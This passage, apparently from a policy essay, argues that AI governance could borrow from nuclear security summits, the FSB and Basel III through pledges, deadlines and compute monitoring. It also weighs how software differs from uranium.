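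Deadlines have already helped a little with AI, since four companies published their frameworks within days of the Paris summit. Burnham's November 2027 date for the Manchester Compact might have a similar effect. But the nuclear deadline was for a job that could be finished, because once a reactor's highly enriched uranium is gone, nobody has to remove it again. The next AI model may need all the same tests as the last one and some new ones.

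That makes having a body to continue the work more important for AI than it was for uranium. The network of AI institutes can compare testing methods, and the UN's scientific panel can describe the evidence, but neither has the job of listing which governments have kept which promises, as the FSB does. Such a body would need no power over companies and could start with a few dozen officials, although the history of Basel III suggests that a public list alone will not make a large country act faster once it has changed its mind.

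Most leaders' main weakness is their lack of control over frontier AI. Ukraine's president could promise to give up uranium because it was in Ukraine. Støre can promise to secure Norwegian hospitals or propose a reporting law, but he can't promise to stop a training run in California. A pledge system like the nuclear one would at least let each leader make promises about what they control, instead of making all of them sign a sentence about things that few of them control.

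### Is software too different from uranium?

The obvious objection to comparing AI with nuclear materials is that uranium is scarce, heavy and slow to make. Ukraine had no uranium left after shipping it away, but a developer that hands over a model's weights can keep a copy, and other people may have copies too. Inspectors can weigh uranium and detect its radiation, but they can't tell from the outside of a computer whether it holds a dangerous model. Uranium enriched in 1960 is just as useful for a bomb today, but AI changes so quickly that a rule written for the best model of 2023 would leave out much of what matters in 2026.

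The objection is very strong once a model's weights are public, but weaker before then. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, housed in data centres that use as much power as a city, and governments can find and count both. In that respect, comparing data centres to enrichment plants works better than comparing finished models to uranium. The comparison with enrichment plants will become less apt if developers learn to train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

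Governments also police uranium less well than people tend to think. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI agency, inspects states to check whether they are diverting material to weapons. But when Holgate wrote in 2018, there were still no binding international rules or inspections to make sure that countries protected their material from thieves. The summits relied instead on voluntary pledges and peer pressure, which leaders could also use for AI.

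Private ownership is a less serious difference. Banks are private and constantly invent new products, yet governments made them send derivatives through clearing houses. Governments could do this because banks need a licence to operate and expect the central bank's help in a crisis. Most frontier developers don't need a licence, but a legislature could require one.

Speed is harder to deal with. Regulators took seven years to finish writing Basel III, and Britain is due to adopt the last part about nine years after that. GPT-4 went from frontier model to obsolete in less time than either. The October 2026 review of the FSB has a partial answer, which is to agree on broad principles for a new risk first and add detailed requirements as people understand it better. For AI, leaders might agree just once that a developer must be able to stop its own model, and leave the required tests to engineers,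 who would know whether the tests still work and could revise them every few months.
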